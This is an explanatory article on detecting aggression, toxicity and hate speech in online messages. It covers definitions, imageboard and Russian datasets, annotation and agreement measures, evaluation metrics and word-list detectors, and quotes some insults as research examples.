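# Detecting aggressive and toxic online messages with classical and neural text classifiers

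## What aggression and toxicity detectors are asked to do

An aggression or toxicity detector is a program that labels whether an online message attacks someone, or scores how likely readers are to find it abusive. Suppose someone asks a cooking forum why her bread never rises and gets the reply "You clearly never read the recipe, you muppet." Most of the reply is criticism that may be correct, but "you muppet" is a mild insult, which friends might use affectionately. The program must return a yes or no, or a score such as 0.6, from the text alone. If it returns a score, someone then has to decide how to interpret it.

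News publishers want such decisions because reading comments is expensive. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched its Perspective scoring service, described news organisations that spent so much money, labour and time sorting through millions of comments that many sites had closed their comment sections. The comment software Coral used Perspective's scores in stages. If a comment scored above a set threshold, the software warned its writer and offered a chance to rephrase. If the revised comment scored below the threshold, it appeared as normal. Otherwise it went to a queue, where a moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment. A false alarm might therefore irritate the writer a little and take up a few seconds of the moderator's time.

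In *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) reviewed 140 publications and the large platforms' own rules. They found that platforms combine human and automatic methods to find forbidden content. On X, formerly Twitter, penalties range from making a post less visible to suspending the account.

Researchers use detectors to count hateful or toxic messages in collections too large to check by hand. Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025), in *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, applied ready-made classifiers to half a million posts from one forum and reported hate in 11.20% of them. Classification errors can distort such a figure, but it can still be accurate if the false alarms and misses cancel out. A moderator reviewing a single comment needs the classifier to be right about that comment.

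### Aggression, toxicity, offence and hate

*Detecting state of aggression in sentences using CNN* (Potapova and Gordeev, 2016) takes its definition of verbal aggression from the communication scholars Infante and Wigley, who describe it as a personality trait, a disposition to attack other people's self-concepts instead of, or in addition to, their positions on a topic. A detector receives single messages from strangers and has no access to their personalities, so for detection verbal aggression is language that attacks a person or group, whether or not it also attacks their position on the topic. The reply about the bread qualifies because it attacks both.

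Mane, Kundu and Sharma (2025), in *A Survey on Online Aggression*, compared several definitions of aggression and proposed one that covers both overt and covert forms, including sarcasm, but requires the harm to be intentional. A program that sees only one sentence often cannot establish intent.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition comes from Google's Jigsaw unit, and many later studies adopted it. Applying this label requires predicting how other people will behave. The raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "I'm not sure". The top two grades differed partly in whether a comment was "very" or only "somewhat" likely to drive someone away.

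Language can be offensive without attacking anyone. The definition that came with OLID, a widely used 2019 dataset, covers insults, threats and plain profanity, so "This damn oven" counts as offensive. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces this definition. The literature does not support treating the labels as nested categories. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) calls offensive content narrower than toxic content, then says that severe but rational criticism can be offensive without being toxic. These statements contradict each other if "narrower" means that all offensive content is also toxic.

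Hate speech is an attack on people because of a group characteristic such as religion, gender or origin, but definitions differ on which characteristics count. Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues include political belief. Meta's definition, one of several compared in *"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023), does not, so an insult to a party's voters is hate speech under the first definition but not the second. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks published definitions down into 14 elements, including the target of the hate and its possible consequences. It also tests definitions of varying detail on three large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots. The choice of definition affected how well the models performed, though not in the same way for each.

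The muppet reply is verbal aggression. It is also offensive because it contains an insult, and probably toxic if the baker is new to the forum, but it is not hate speech under any of these definitions. Flagging it is therefore correct if a program is meant to detect aggression, but a mistake if the same program is meant to detect hate speech.

How often a detector is right can depend heavily on whether its task is to find hate speech or offensive language of any kind. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected about 25,000 tweets, each containing at least one term from a list of hate speech vocabulary, and had at least three people label each tweet. Majorities judged 5% to be hate speech and 76% to be offensive but not hateful. A program that flagged every tweet would therefore be right about one time in twenty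 if its task were to find hate speech, and about four times in five if its task were to find any offensive language. Davidson and colleagues concluded that studies that merge the two labels wrongly treat many people as hate speakers.

### Imageboards

Most of the data in the studies that Shahi and Majchrzak reviewed came from Twitter, largely because tweets were once easy to obtain. Fewer studies have used imageboards, which are forums where users post short messages and images anonymously, without registering. The best-known English-language imageboard is 4chan, which opened in 2003. Its Russian counterpart, 2ch.hk, opened in 2009.

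*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes how 4chan works. A user starts a thread by posting an image and a message to a board on a particular subject, and others reply. Each reply moves the thread to the top of the board, up to 300 times on the politics board, /pol/. A new thread pushes out the one with the least recent reply, which the site archives and then deletes seven days later. Volunteer "janitors" can remove posts and recommend bans, but they rarely do either on /pol/.

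Potapova and Gordeev chose 4chan and 2ch.hk because aggressive messages are abundant there. Toxic comments are fairly rare on most sites, and Li and colleagues point out that people must read and label many documents to find enough of them. Light moderation also leaves up much that another site would have deleted before researchers could collect it. 4chan also offers its text through a public interface. For *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), researchers fetched the list of live threads every five minutes and copied each thread once it had dropped off the board. Papasavva and colleagues published 134.5 million posts from /pol/, collected this way over three and a half years. About 6% of the threads vanished before the program could copy them, apparently because janitors had removed them, so the archive is still slightly filtered.

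A detector that works well on /pol/ may work poorly on a newspaper's comment section, because abuse is very common on imageboards and their users have their own slang ("kek" for laughter, "anon" for a fellow poster).

### From a message to a decision

A classifier works on numbers, so a program must first convert the message into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, usually words and punctuation marks and sometimes pieces of words. The muppet reply has ten, counting the comma and the full stop. Many programs then reduce each word to its stem by removing its ending, so that "insults", "insulted" and "insulting" all count as "insult". Stemming can also merge words that should stay separate. Davidson and colleagues checked that their stemmer kept a short and a long form of the same homophobic slur separate. The distinction mattered because the short form appeared in both hateful and merely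 offensive tweets, while the long form was generally associated with hate speech.

A feature is a number that the program computes from the message, such as how often "muppet" occurs, how many exclamation marks it has, or how long the text is. Davidson and colleagues counted single words and sequences of two or three words, gave less weight to those that appear in many tweets, and added counts of syllables, hashtags and links. Potapova and Gordeev used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to measure how close the words of a message are to a chosen set of aggressive words.

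The classifier turns features into a label or a score. It learns its rule from a training set of messages that people have already labelled. If "muppet" occurs there only once, in an insult, the classifier may learn to treat every post containing the word as abuse, even one about a puppet show. Checking it on the training messages won't reveal this error, because it performs very well on them. Researchers therefore keep some labelled messages out of training as a test set. Potapova and Gordeev trained on 90% of their messages and tested on the other 10%.

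### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix compares the program's decisions with the labels that people gave. The invented example below is for a test set of 1,000 messages, 100 of them toxic.

| | Program flags it | Program lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic message | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless message | 20 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which here is 60 plus 880 out of 1,000, or 94%. A program that never flags anything would score 90% on the same messages, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds.

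Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of toxic messages that the program flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. A platform that suspends accounts automatically should prioritize precision, while a moderator who reviews every flag can accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall. Someone using the flags to measure how common abuse is would report that 8% of these messages are toxic. The true prevalence, the share of all messages that are toxic, is 10%. The estimate is too low because the 20 false alarms offset only half of the 40 misses.

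F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table, this gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall. A program that flagged all 1,000 messages would have 100% recall and 10% precision. Its F1 would be 0.18, while an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55.

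With more than two labels, each label has its own precision and recall, and the overall figures can be high even when those for one label are low. Davidson and colleagues' classifier, which sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, had an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90. For hate speech alone, the figures were 0.44 and 0.61. Hateful tweets made up about a twentieth of the sample, so errors on them had little effect on the overall figures.

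All these measures require yes-or-no decisions, which depend on the threshold when a detector returns a score. Two further measures cover all thresholds. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every toxic message scores higher than every harmless one. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Random scores give a value close to the prevalence, about 0.1 in the example above, so average precision is more sensitive than ROC-AUC to false alarms when toxic messages are rare.

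### The families of method

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) starts its account of detection with word lists, which flag any message containing a term marked as abusive. Classical classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, came next and fit a rule to features that researchers choose by hand. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) automate much of this feature selection by sliding small learned pattern detectors along the words or characters of a message. Transformers, such as Google's BERT, process each word in the context of the others, and researchers usually train them on large amounts of general text before adapting them to labelled messages. Large language models, which are very large transformers, can label a message when given a plain-language definition of toxicity, even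 without labelled examples.

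## Collecting and labelling messages

To build a training set, researchers choose a source, draw a sample, write guidelines, have people label the messages, measure how much the labellers agree, and resolve their disagreements. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to fix later. For example, if the sample contains no sarcasm, careful labelling will not teach the classifier to recognize it.

### Choosing a source

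Because abuse is rare in most places, researchers usually start where they expect to find it. Kumar, Reganti and colleagues (2018), in *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data*, took comments from more than 40 Facebook pages, including those of Indian news channels, political parties and student groups. They added tweets with hashtags about a beef ban, election results and cricket matches between India and Pakistan. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression*, looked for misogyny in comments on YouTube videos about subjects such as women's fashion, celebrity gossip and violent crime involving women. Even there, only about 11% of all comments and about 4% of the English comments were misogynistic.

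Saitov and Derczynski (2021), in *Abusive Language Recognition in Russian*, began with a published collection of tweets by Russian trolls, but found much less abuse in it than they had expected. They then labelled 1,385 passages from the Russian subtitles of the cartoon series *South Park*, of which 307 (22%) were abusive. However, American scriptwriters wrote the original lines, and most of them belong to eight-year-old characters, so a detector trained only on these subtitles might learn little about how Russians insult each other on a forum.

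The source of the messages also determines their topics. Most of the aggressive messages that Kumar, Reganti and colleagues collected were political, so a classifier trained on them may learn to treat a politician's name as a sign of aggression.

### Random and targeted samples

In a random sample, every message from the source has the same chance of selection, so abuse appears in roughly its true proportion and usual variety, including sarcasm, misspelled slurs and insults made of ordinary words. However, annotators must read many harmless messages to find the toxic ones. If 1% of messages are toxic, finding 1,000 toxic ones means reading about 100,000 messages, which requires about 300,000 judgments if three annotators label each message.

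Searching by keyword takes much less effort. Of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues found with their list of hate speech terms, about four-fifths were hateful or offensive. That proportion doesn't measure how common abuse is on Twitter, because the search favoured abusive tweets. Every tweet in the set contains a listed term, so the set leaves out attacks that avoid those terms, as well as most ordinary conversation.

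For *Detecting ethnicity-targeted hate speech in Russian social media texts* (2021), Pronoza, Panicheva and colleagues wanted a sample that was representative of real messages. They listed names for 115 ethnic groups, including slurs, and bought all the messages posted on Russian-language social media in 2014 and 2015 that contained at least one of these names. About 80% came from VKontakte, a network similar to Facebook. After removing duplicates, they had 2,660,222 messages. Although the messages were selected by keyword, most of the keywords name groups without insulting them, so the collection includes friendly and neutral messages as well as hostile ones.

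Pronoza and colleagues drew 14,998 messages of 20 to 90 words at random from this collection, taking extra messages about groups that people seldom mention. At least three trained annotators read each message and judged the writer's attitude to every ethnic group in it. Each label therefore applied to one group in one text. In one message, a woman writes fondly of her Azerbaijani boyfriend and adds that Russians drink and do not want to work. A single label for the whole text would hide the difference between the two attitudes, and a search for common insults could easily miss the message.

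Pronoza and colleagues kept 11,067 pairs from this random sample, and 12% of them were negative, which was their broad criterion for hate speech. They then trained a classifier on these pairs, ran it on the full collection and added 985 of the pairs that it flagged as negative. Annotators agreed with the classifier on 69% of the added pairs, which raised the share of negative pairs to 17% in the final set of 12,052.

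The loss of variety is harder to measure. A classifier tends to find messages that resemble its training examples, and a keyword search finds only messages with the listed words. Pronoza and colleagues write that most earlier collections consist of extreme cases, and that their own sample contains a much higher proportion of subtle hostility. A mixture like theirs is a reasonable compromise for a training set. Estimating prevalence would require the random part alone, with a correction for the extra messages about rarely mentioned groups.

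### Writing the guidelines

Annotators need to know whether to apply a rule or give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one standard whether or not they agree with it, while descriptive guidelines let them judge for themselves, and the researchers treat their disagreements as information.

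A platform that enforces its own rules needs prescriptive labels so that its detector treats the same insult the same way every time. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends them for content moderation. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know who finds a comment hurtful. One survey that Röttger and colleagues discuss found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. A single label per comment would hide this difference. Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, which is another reason to ask a range of readers.

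Both approaches take a lot of work. To represent a population's views of each message, researchers need dozens or even hundreds of annotators from that population. One study collected judgments from 641 people, but on only 15 texts. The prescriptive approach needs fewer annotators but much longer guidelines, and someone must decide whose standard to impose. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long.

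Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by giving the same 200 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed on average 74% of the time. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 94% of the time. The third made the same decision with only a short definition, and agreed 73% of the time. These annotators apparently relied on their own opinions. Researchers who provide only a short definition may therefore believe they are imposing a standard when they are mostly collecting opinions, and from too few people for a useful survey.

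Bhattacharya and colleagues, for example, wrote detailed guidelines for labelling misogyny. An attack on a woman counted as misogyny only if the writer attacked her because of her gender. For a joke, annotators imagined a target of another gender, and if the joke no longer worked, they labelled it as gendered. A description of a sexist practice did not count unless the writer endorsed the practice or showed an underlying bias. Such rules make labels more consistent, but people can still reasonably dispute the rules.

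### Overt and covert aggression

Guidelines must also define the set of labels. Mane and colleagues found that some studies only separate aggressive from non-aggressive messages, while others grade the intensity of the aggression or separate open from hidden attacks. The best-known scheme of this last kind comes from Kumar, Reganti and colleagues. It became the basis of the shared tasks at the workshop on Trolling, Aggression and Cyberbullying (TRAC). In these competitions, teams use the same labelled data to build classifiers that detect aggression.

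The scheme has three labels. A message is overtly aggressive if the writer attacks openly, using aggressive words or sentence structures. It is covertly aggressive if the writer attacks indirectly, as in much satire, many rhetorical questions and insincere politeness. All other messages are non-aggressive. Khandelwal and Kumar (2020), in *A Unified System for Aggression Identification in English Code-Mixed and Uni-Lingual Texts*, give this example of covert aggression: "Dear India, stop playing with the emotions of your people for votes."

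Some readers would call that ordinary political criticism. The sentence contains no insult, so the label depends on what the reader thinks the writer meant. Another covert example, from Kumar, Reganti and colleagues, is the question "can an anti-national get bail?" An annotator has to know that "anti-national" is an accusation of disloyalty to India, guess whom the writer has in mind and decide whether the question is sincere. Much of this information is in the surrounding conversation or the news at the time, and a classifier given one comment at a time has neither. Kumar, Reganti and colleagues deliberately let annotators use their own interpretation instead of fixing which words and structures count.

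*Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) describes the first TRAC task, in which teams built classifiers from 15,000 labelled Facebook comments in English and 15,000 in Hindi. The best system in each language reached a weighted F1 of 0.64, an average over the three labels that gives more weight to the common ones. Some participants complained about the labels, and the organisers conceded that some looked "highly implausible". *Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks* (2021) also reports improbable labels in the data. Annotators were told to mark any message they did not understand as non-aggressive, which may have contributed to the problem. Some predictions scored as errors may therefore have been correct.

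### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same messages independently, the share on which they agree gives a first idea of how reliable the labels are. But this share can be high merely because most messages are harmless. Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label 100 messages:

| | B says aggressive | B says not aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A says aggressive | 10 | 5 |
| A says not aggressive | 5 | 80 |

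The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 messages, so observed agreement is 0.90. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator labels 15 messages "aggressive" and 85 "not aggressive". If they labelled at random in these proportions, both would choose "aggressive" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the messages and "not aggressive" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.745.

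kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is only 0.61 here, despite 90% agreement, because the annotators agreed on only half of the 20 messages that at least one of them called aggressive. If they had agreed on 45 aggressive and 45 harmless messages and disagreed on the other ten, with each annotator calling five of those aggressive, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

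Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinions and 0.15 with the short definition, so the 74% and 73% agreement in the last two groups was not far above chance. Gusev (2022), in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, had five crowd workers judge whether each text in a set was toxic. Their average agreement was 90%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.46. Only about a tenth of the texts in the resulting test set were toxic, so much of the agreement was on harmless texts.

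Raw agreement is easy to confuse with measures that correct for chance, such as alpha. In a pilot for the TRAC labels, four annotators reached an alpha of 0.49 on about 500 messages. Kumar, Reganti and colleagues then defined their categories more rigorously and reported agreement of just over 72% in a second round, which they considered significantly higher. If the 72% is raw agreement, as it appears to be, the two figures are not comparable. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be one third and the corrected value about 0.58, a smaller improvement over 0.49 than 72% would be. If some labels were more common than others, the corrected value would be even lower.

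A low agreement value under prescriptive guidelines indicates that annotators made mistakes or that the rules are unclear, and researchers should find out which. If the guidelines are descriptive, it may just mean that people disagree about the messages.

### Settling disputes

Most classifiers need one label per message, so researchers must resolve disagreements between annotators. Gusev took a majority vote. Bhattacharya and colleagues found in a trial that about 75% of labels were unanimous. For the rest, they tested the comment against counterexamples, consulted native speakers and people from outside the project, and voted if they still disagreed. Annotators could also mark a comment as doubtful and return to it later. Such discussion can improve the guidelines as well as the labels, but it takes far longer than a vote.

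Pronoza and colleagues obtained 27,165 pairs of a group and a text from their 14,998 messages, but kept only the 11,067 pairs on which at least two annotators agreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the sample is less representative than the random draw suggests, since ambiguous cases are the most likely to have been removed. A detector may therefore do better on such a test set than on a live site, where it also has to classify ambiguous cases.

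Röttger and colleagues object to reducing the answers to a single label when the guidelines are descriptive, because a majority vote discards the minority views that the researchers set out to record. A classifier can instead learn from the share of readers who gave each answer, such as the three in five who found a message toxic.

### Russian comments from 2ch.hk, Pikabu and ok.ru

The Russian Language Toxic Comments dataset, one of the main Russian datasets, appeared anonymously in 2019 on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. It came with no explanation of how the comments were chosen or labelled, so nobody outside the project can check most of these steps. According to Smetanin's *RuBERT-Toxic*, it contains 14,412 comments from 2ch.hk and Pikabu, a Russian site where users post and discuss stories. Of these, 4,826, or about a third, are labelled toxic. Since the sampling method is unknown, that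 share does not show how common toxicity is on either site.

Before using the labels, Smetanin checked them by having crowd workers relabel 3,000 of the comments under Jigsaw's instructions for toxicity, with three to eight people judging each one. He combined their answers by weighting each worker's votes according to an estimate of how often that worker errs. Krippendorff's alpha among the workers was 0.81, and Cohen's kappa between the new labels and the original ones was 0.68. He accepted the dataset as valid, which is reasonable for toxicity in Jigsaw's sense. When Saitov and Derczynski labelled all 14,412 comments under OLID's broader definition, which includes plain profanity, they counted 5,597 as abusive, 771 more than the original labels had marked as toxic. Pronoza and colleagues observe that most of the toxic comments are full of obscene words, which may also make them unusually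 easy to recognize.

Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, merged this dataset with a much larger one from the social network ok.ru, also known as Odnoklassniki. The ok.ru comments come from a competition for automatic classifiers. According to Hugging Face's *Toxic Russian Comments Dataset*, each comment has one or more of four labels: normal, insult, threat and obscenity. Obscenity here means describing or threatening a sexual assault, so swearing at an object, such as an oven, does not seem to fit any of the three toxic labels.

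Published sizes for the merged set differ. Dementieva and colleagues report 163,187 texts, 19% of them toxic. The page for Hugging Face's *russian_toxicity_classifier*, a model trained on a merger of the same two sources, lists 26,270 comments in a test set that is a tenth of the data, which implies a total of about 262,700. The larger figure matches the sizes of the parts, since Hugging Face's *RuBERT Multi-Task Toxicity Classifier* lists 248,288 comments from ok.ru. About 95% of the comments in that version come from ok.ru, so a detector could score well on the merged test set while doing badly on posts from 2ch.hk.

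## Matching messages against a list of offensive words

The simplest detectors check whether a message contains words from a lexicon, a list of words that its makers regard as signs of aggression or toxicity. They need no training set, but testing them still requires labeled messages.

### How the matching works

The program first normalises the text. It converts capitals to lower case and may undo common disguises, so that "MUPP3T" and "muuuppet" both become "muppet". Then it splits the text into tokens and compares them with the list.

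A filter that matches whole words misses "muppets" if the list contains only "muppet". Matching stems solves this, which matters more in a language like Russian, where most words have many endings. Searching for the listed letters anywhere in the text catches compounds such as "megamuppet", but it also finds offensive words inside harmless ones. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that accepts a match only if it has a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence on both sides, so "ass" does not match "bass" or "assistant".

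Finally, the program uses the matches to decide whether to flag the message. It can flag every message with at least one match, or count the matches and divide by the length of the message, since long messages have more chances to contain a listed word. Some lists also give each word a weight. Suppose "muppet" has a weight of 0.4 and "idiot" 0.7, and the program flags messages that reach 0.5. It would flag "you idiot" but not the reply to the baker. It would also flag "I finally finished *The Idiot*", because it cannot distinguish the insult from the title of Dostoevsky's novel.

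A mistaken flag is easy to trace because anyone can see which word caused it. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), a survey of detection methods, lists this among the advantages of lexicons. If the filter flags messages about Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, a moderator can lower the weight of "idiot" or add the title as an exception, and the change takes effect at once. Correcting a trained classifier usually means collecting more examples and retraining it. A lexicon detector also takes little compute to run and is quick to set up once the list exists, but keeping the list current takes more work, especially in several languages.

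### Obscenity and aggression on 2ch.hk

Potapova and Gordeev (2015), in *Determination of the Internet Anonymity Influence on the Level of Aggression*, published counts that show how well a list of obscene words would detect aggression on a Russian imageboard. In January 2015 they collected 2,656 posts from 35 threads on 2ch.hk. A native Russian speaker noted whether each post was aggressive and whether it contained obscenity. Of the 333 aggressive posts, 175 contained obscenity. Another 218 posts were obscene but not aggressive.

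They did not test a detector on these posts. But suppose a program had a perfect list of obscenities, which matched every obscene word in every spelling and nothing else. Used as an aggression detector, it would produce this confusion matrix:

| | Obscene, so the program flags it | Not obscene, so it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive post | 175 | 158 |
| Other post | 218 | 2,105 |

Precision would be 44.5% (175 of 393), recall 52.6% (175 of 333), and F1 48.2%. Accuracy would be 85.8%, lower than the 87.5% a program would get by flagging nothing, because the list adds 218 false alarms and finds only 175 aggressive posts.

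The list would still be useful to a moderator. Among the obscene posts, 44.5% were aggressive, compared with 7.0% of the rest (158 of 2,263), so reading the flagged posts first would save a lot of time. The share of posts flagged, 14.8%, would also be a tolerable estimate of the share that were aggressive, 12.5%. But more than half of the flags would be wrong, which is far too many for automatic suspensions.

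A real list of obscenities would probably do worse, because it would miss some spellings. A lexicon could do better than the perfect obscenity list if it included non-obscene insults or left out obscenities rarely used in attacks. All these figures depend on 35 threads and, apparently, a single reading of each post, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed.

The study's abstract gives a different figure, stating that obscene words on 2ch.hk expressed aggression "only in 60.4% of cases". This is the 333 aggressive posts divided by the 551 posts that were aggressive, obscene or both, so it wrongly includes 158 aggressive posts that contained no obscenity. The share of obscene posts that were aggressive is 44.5%, which is stronger evidence than the published figure that Russian obscenity often has nothing to do with aggression. However, Potapova and Gordeev go too far in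 concluding that obscenity has no direct dependence on aggression, since obscene posts in their data were more than six times as likely as other posts to be aggressive.

### Insults without obscenity, and obscenity without insults

Nearly half of the aggressive posts (162) attacked other participants for real or imagined failings, such as their age, sexual orientation or state of mind. Another 70 attacked a nationality and 61 a political group. Many of these attacks can be made without obscene words. On 2ch.hk, "школьник" ("schoolboy") is an insult for someone whose opinions seem childish. The detector misses this insult if the word isn't on its list, but flags conversations about schools if it is. "Get treated" and "intellect is not connected to the brain" are even harder to detect with a list because no single word in them is offensive.

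Users also make up new insults. They combine "propaganda" with a vulgar word for a condom to get "пропагандон", or add a pejorative suffix to the word for Russians to get "русня". A list of whole words misses such an insult until somebody notices it and adds it. Searching for parts of words would find some of the blends, but would also produce more accidental matches.

One way to find a forum's own vocabulary is to compare its messages with ordinary text. Potapova and Gordeev looked for words that are frequent on 2ch.hk but absent from OpenCorpora, a Russian collection of journalism, fiction, blogs and Wikipedia articles. The top result was "sage", a software command that belongs in the forum's e-mail field but that users type in the message to show that they disagree with a topic or an opinion. They often write it in Russian letters as "сажа", which is also the ordinary word for soot. The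 comparison therefore missed the Russian spelling, and a word list that included it would also flag posts about soot. Comparing pairs of words worked better and picked out "сажа сажа" ("soot soot"), because people don't normally say this.

The false alarms come from obscenities that weren't meant as insults. On 2ch.hk people used them as interjections, as filler with no emotional charge, in place of ordinary verbs, to express indifference, and as a form of address. One user called the other participants by a homophobic slur while asking them to identify an object. The study did not count this as an insult, though a reader from outside the forum might have. If the program were meant to detect toxicity instead, some of the 218 false alarms would be correct flags, and its precision would be higher.

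### Obscenity rates and anonymity

In their 2015 study, Potapova and Gordeev mainly wanted to find out whether anonymity makes people more aggressive. They used obscenity as a marker of aggression and compared much larger collections from four sites. The last column gives obscene words as a share of all words other than function words such as "and".

| Site | Language | Anonymous | Words collected | Obscene words |
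|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | English | Yes | 2,109,712 | 3.55% |
| MDK, a community on VKontakte | Russian | No | 29,476 | 1.37% |
| 2ch.hk | Russian | Yes | 2,648,077 | 0.81% |
| iichan.hk | Russian | Yes | 1,173,309 | 0.01% |

They concluded that anonymity does not influence how much obscenity people use, since the rate was higher on MDK, where users have accounts, than on 2ch.hk. The figures show that an anonymous forum can have less obscenity than one with accounts, but they are much too weak to show that anonymity has no effect. The MDK sample is tiny and comes from a time when users were exchanging virtual gifts and repeatedly posting the same words to get attention. The sites also differ in topics and moderation, and any of these factors could hide an effect of anonymity. Comparisons between 4chan and the Russian sites also depend on which words count as obscene in each language.

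The rate on iichan.hk is simpler to explain, because the site blocks messages containing obscene words and its moderators often ban users who break the rules. This is good evidence that such measures reduce obscenity. It is less clear that they reduce aggression, since 47% of the aggressive posts on 2ch.hk contained no obscenity and would have passed such a filter.

### Counting slurs on /pol/

Researchers have also used word lists to measure hate speech. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* searched about 8.3 million posts from 4chan's politics board for terms from Hatebase, a website where the public contributes words that can express hate. The list had more than 1,000 terms, and the search matched various forms of each, such as "retard" and "retarded". The researchers first removed some ambiguous entries by hand, such as "india", a variant of a term used in Mexico for people of Afro-Mexican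 origin, which would have matched every mention of the country.

At least one term from the list appeared in 12% of posts on /pol/, compared with 7.3% on the international board, 6.3% on the sports board and 2.2% in a sample of tweets. The researchers acknowledged that some uses might be ironic, but argued that the great majority on a board like /pol/ were probably hateful. They did not report checking a sample of the matches.

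Such a check can greatly change the estimate. Of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues found with Hatebase terms, only 5% were hate speech. Another 16.6% were not even offensive, and some of these matched only because the list contained words such as "charlie" and "bird". The 5% figure does not apply to /pol/, where the list was cleaner and the users more hostile. Still, the 12% figure for /pol/ is the share of posts containing a listed word. The share containing hate speech could be well below that, or above it if many hateful posts use no listed word. The similar figure that Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues got from trained classifiers is weak confirmation, because two methods can flag the same number of posts without flagging the same ones.

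Comparisons between sites are safer if people use the words in similar ways on each. Otherwise, even the size of the difference is unreliable. If 80% of the matching posts on /pol/ were hateful but only 20% of the matching tweets were, hateful matches would make up 9.6% of /pol/ posts and 0.44% of tweets. That is a 22-fold difference, while the shares that match the list differ by a factor of 5.5.

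The target of a word may also change. "Goy", a word for non-Jews that can be derogatory, was among the 15 most common terms on /pol/. Users there called each other "goys" to suggest that someone was submitting to Jewish manipulation. Such posts are hostile to Jews, although the list classifies the word as an insult to non-Jews.

People can also avoid listed words on purpose. On 22 September 2016, after Google had announced a system for detecting abuse, a thread on /pol/ urged users to replace a slur for black people with "Google" and one for Jews with "Skype". Use of "Google" on the board rose to more than five times its normal rate that day, and use of "Skype" to almost twice. Adding the two names to a list would not have worked, since most people who write "Google" mean the company. But the burst was over within four days, and the original slurs remained as common as before. On Twitter,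 the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. Users with a stronger reason to avoid a filter might be more persistent.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a short, precise list over a long one that catches more, and they published such a list, a reduced version of Hatebase. A longer list may be better for collecting messages that people will label, because annotators can reject the false alarms.

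### Lists for many languages

Translating an existing list is much faster than writing a new one for every language. HurtLex began as an Italian lexicon of hate words in 17 categories, compiled by the linguist Tullio De Mauro. In *Hurtlex* (2018), Bassignana, Basile and Patti expanded it with databases that link words of similar meaning, and experts annotated the results. The team, at the University of Turin, translated it semi-automatically into more than 50 languages. *Cross-lingual Capsule Network for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2021) takes 6,287 English, 4,286 Italian and 3,565 Spanish words from it.

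The length of a word list is a poor guide to its quality. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that a native speaker recognised only 2,231 of the 3,015 Czech entries, or 74%, as correct Czech words. The speaker judged only whether each entry was a Czech word, counting slang and regional words, so the share that is offensive may be lower. Missing translations of real insults are a bigger problem for a detector than misspelled or non-existent words, which do little harm because they rarely match anything.

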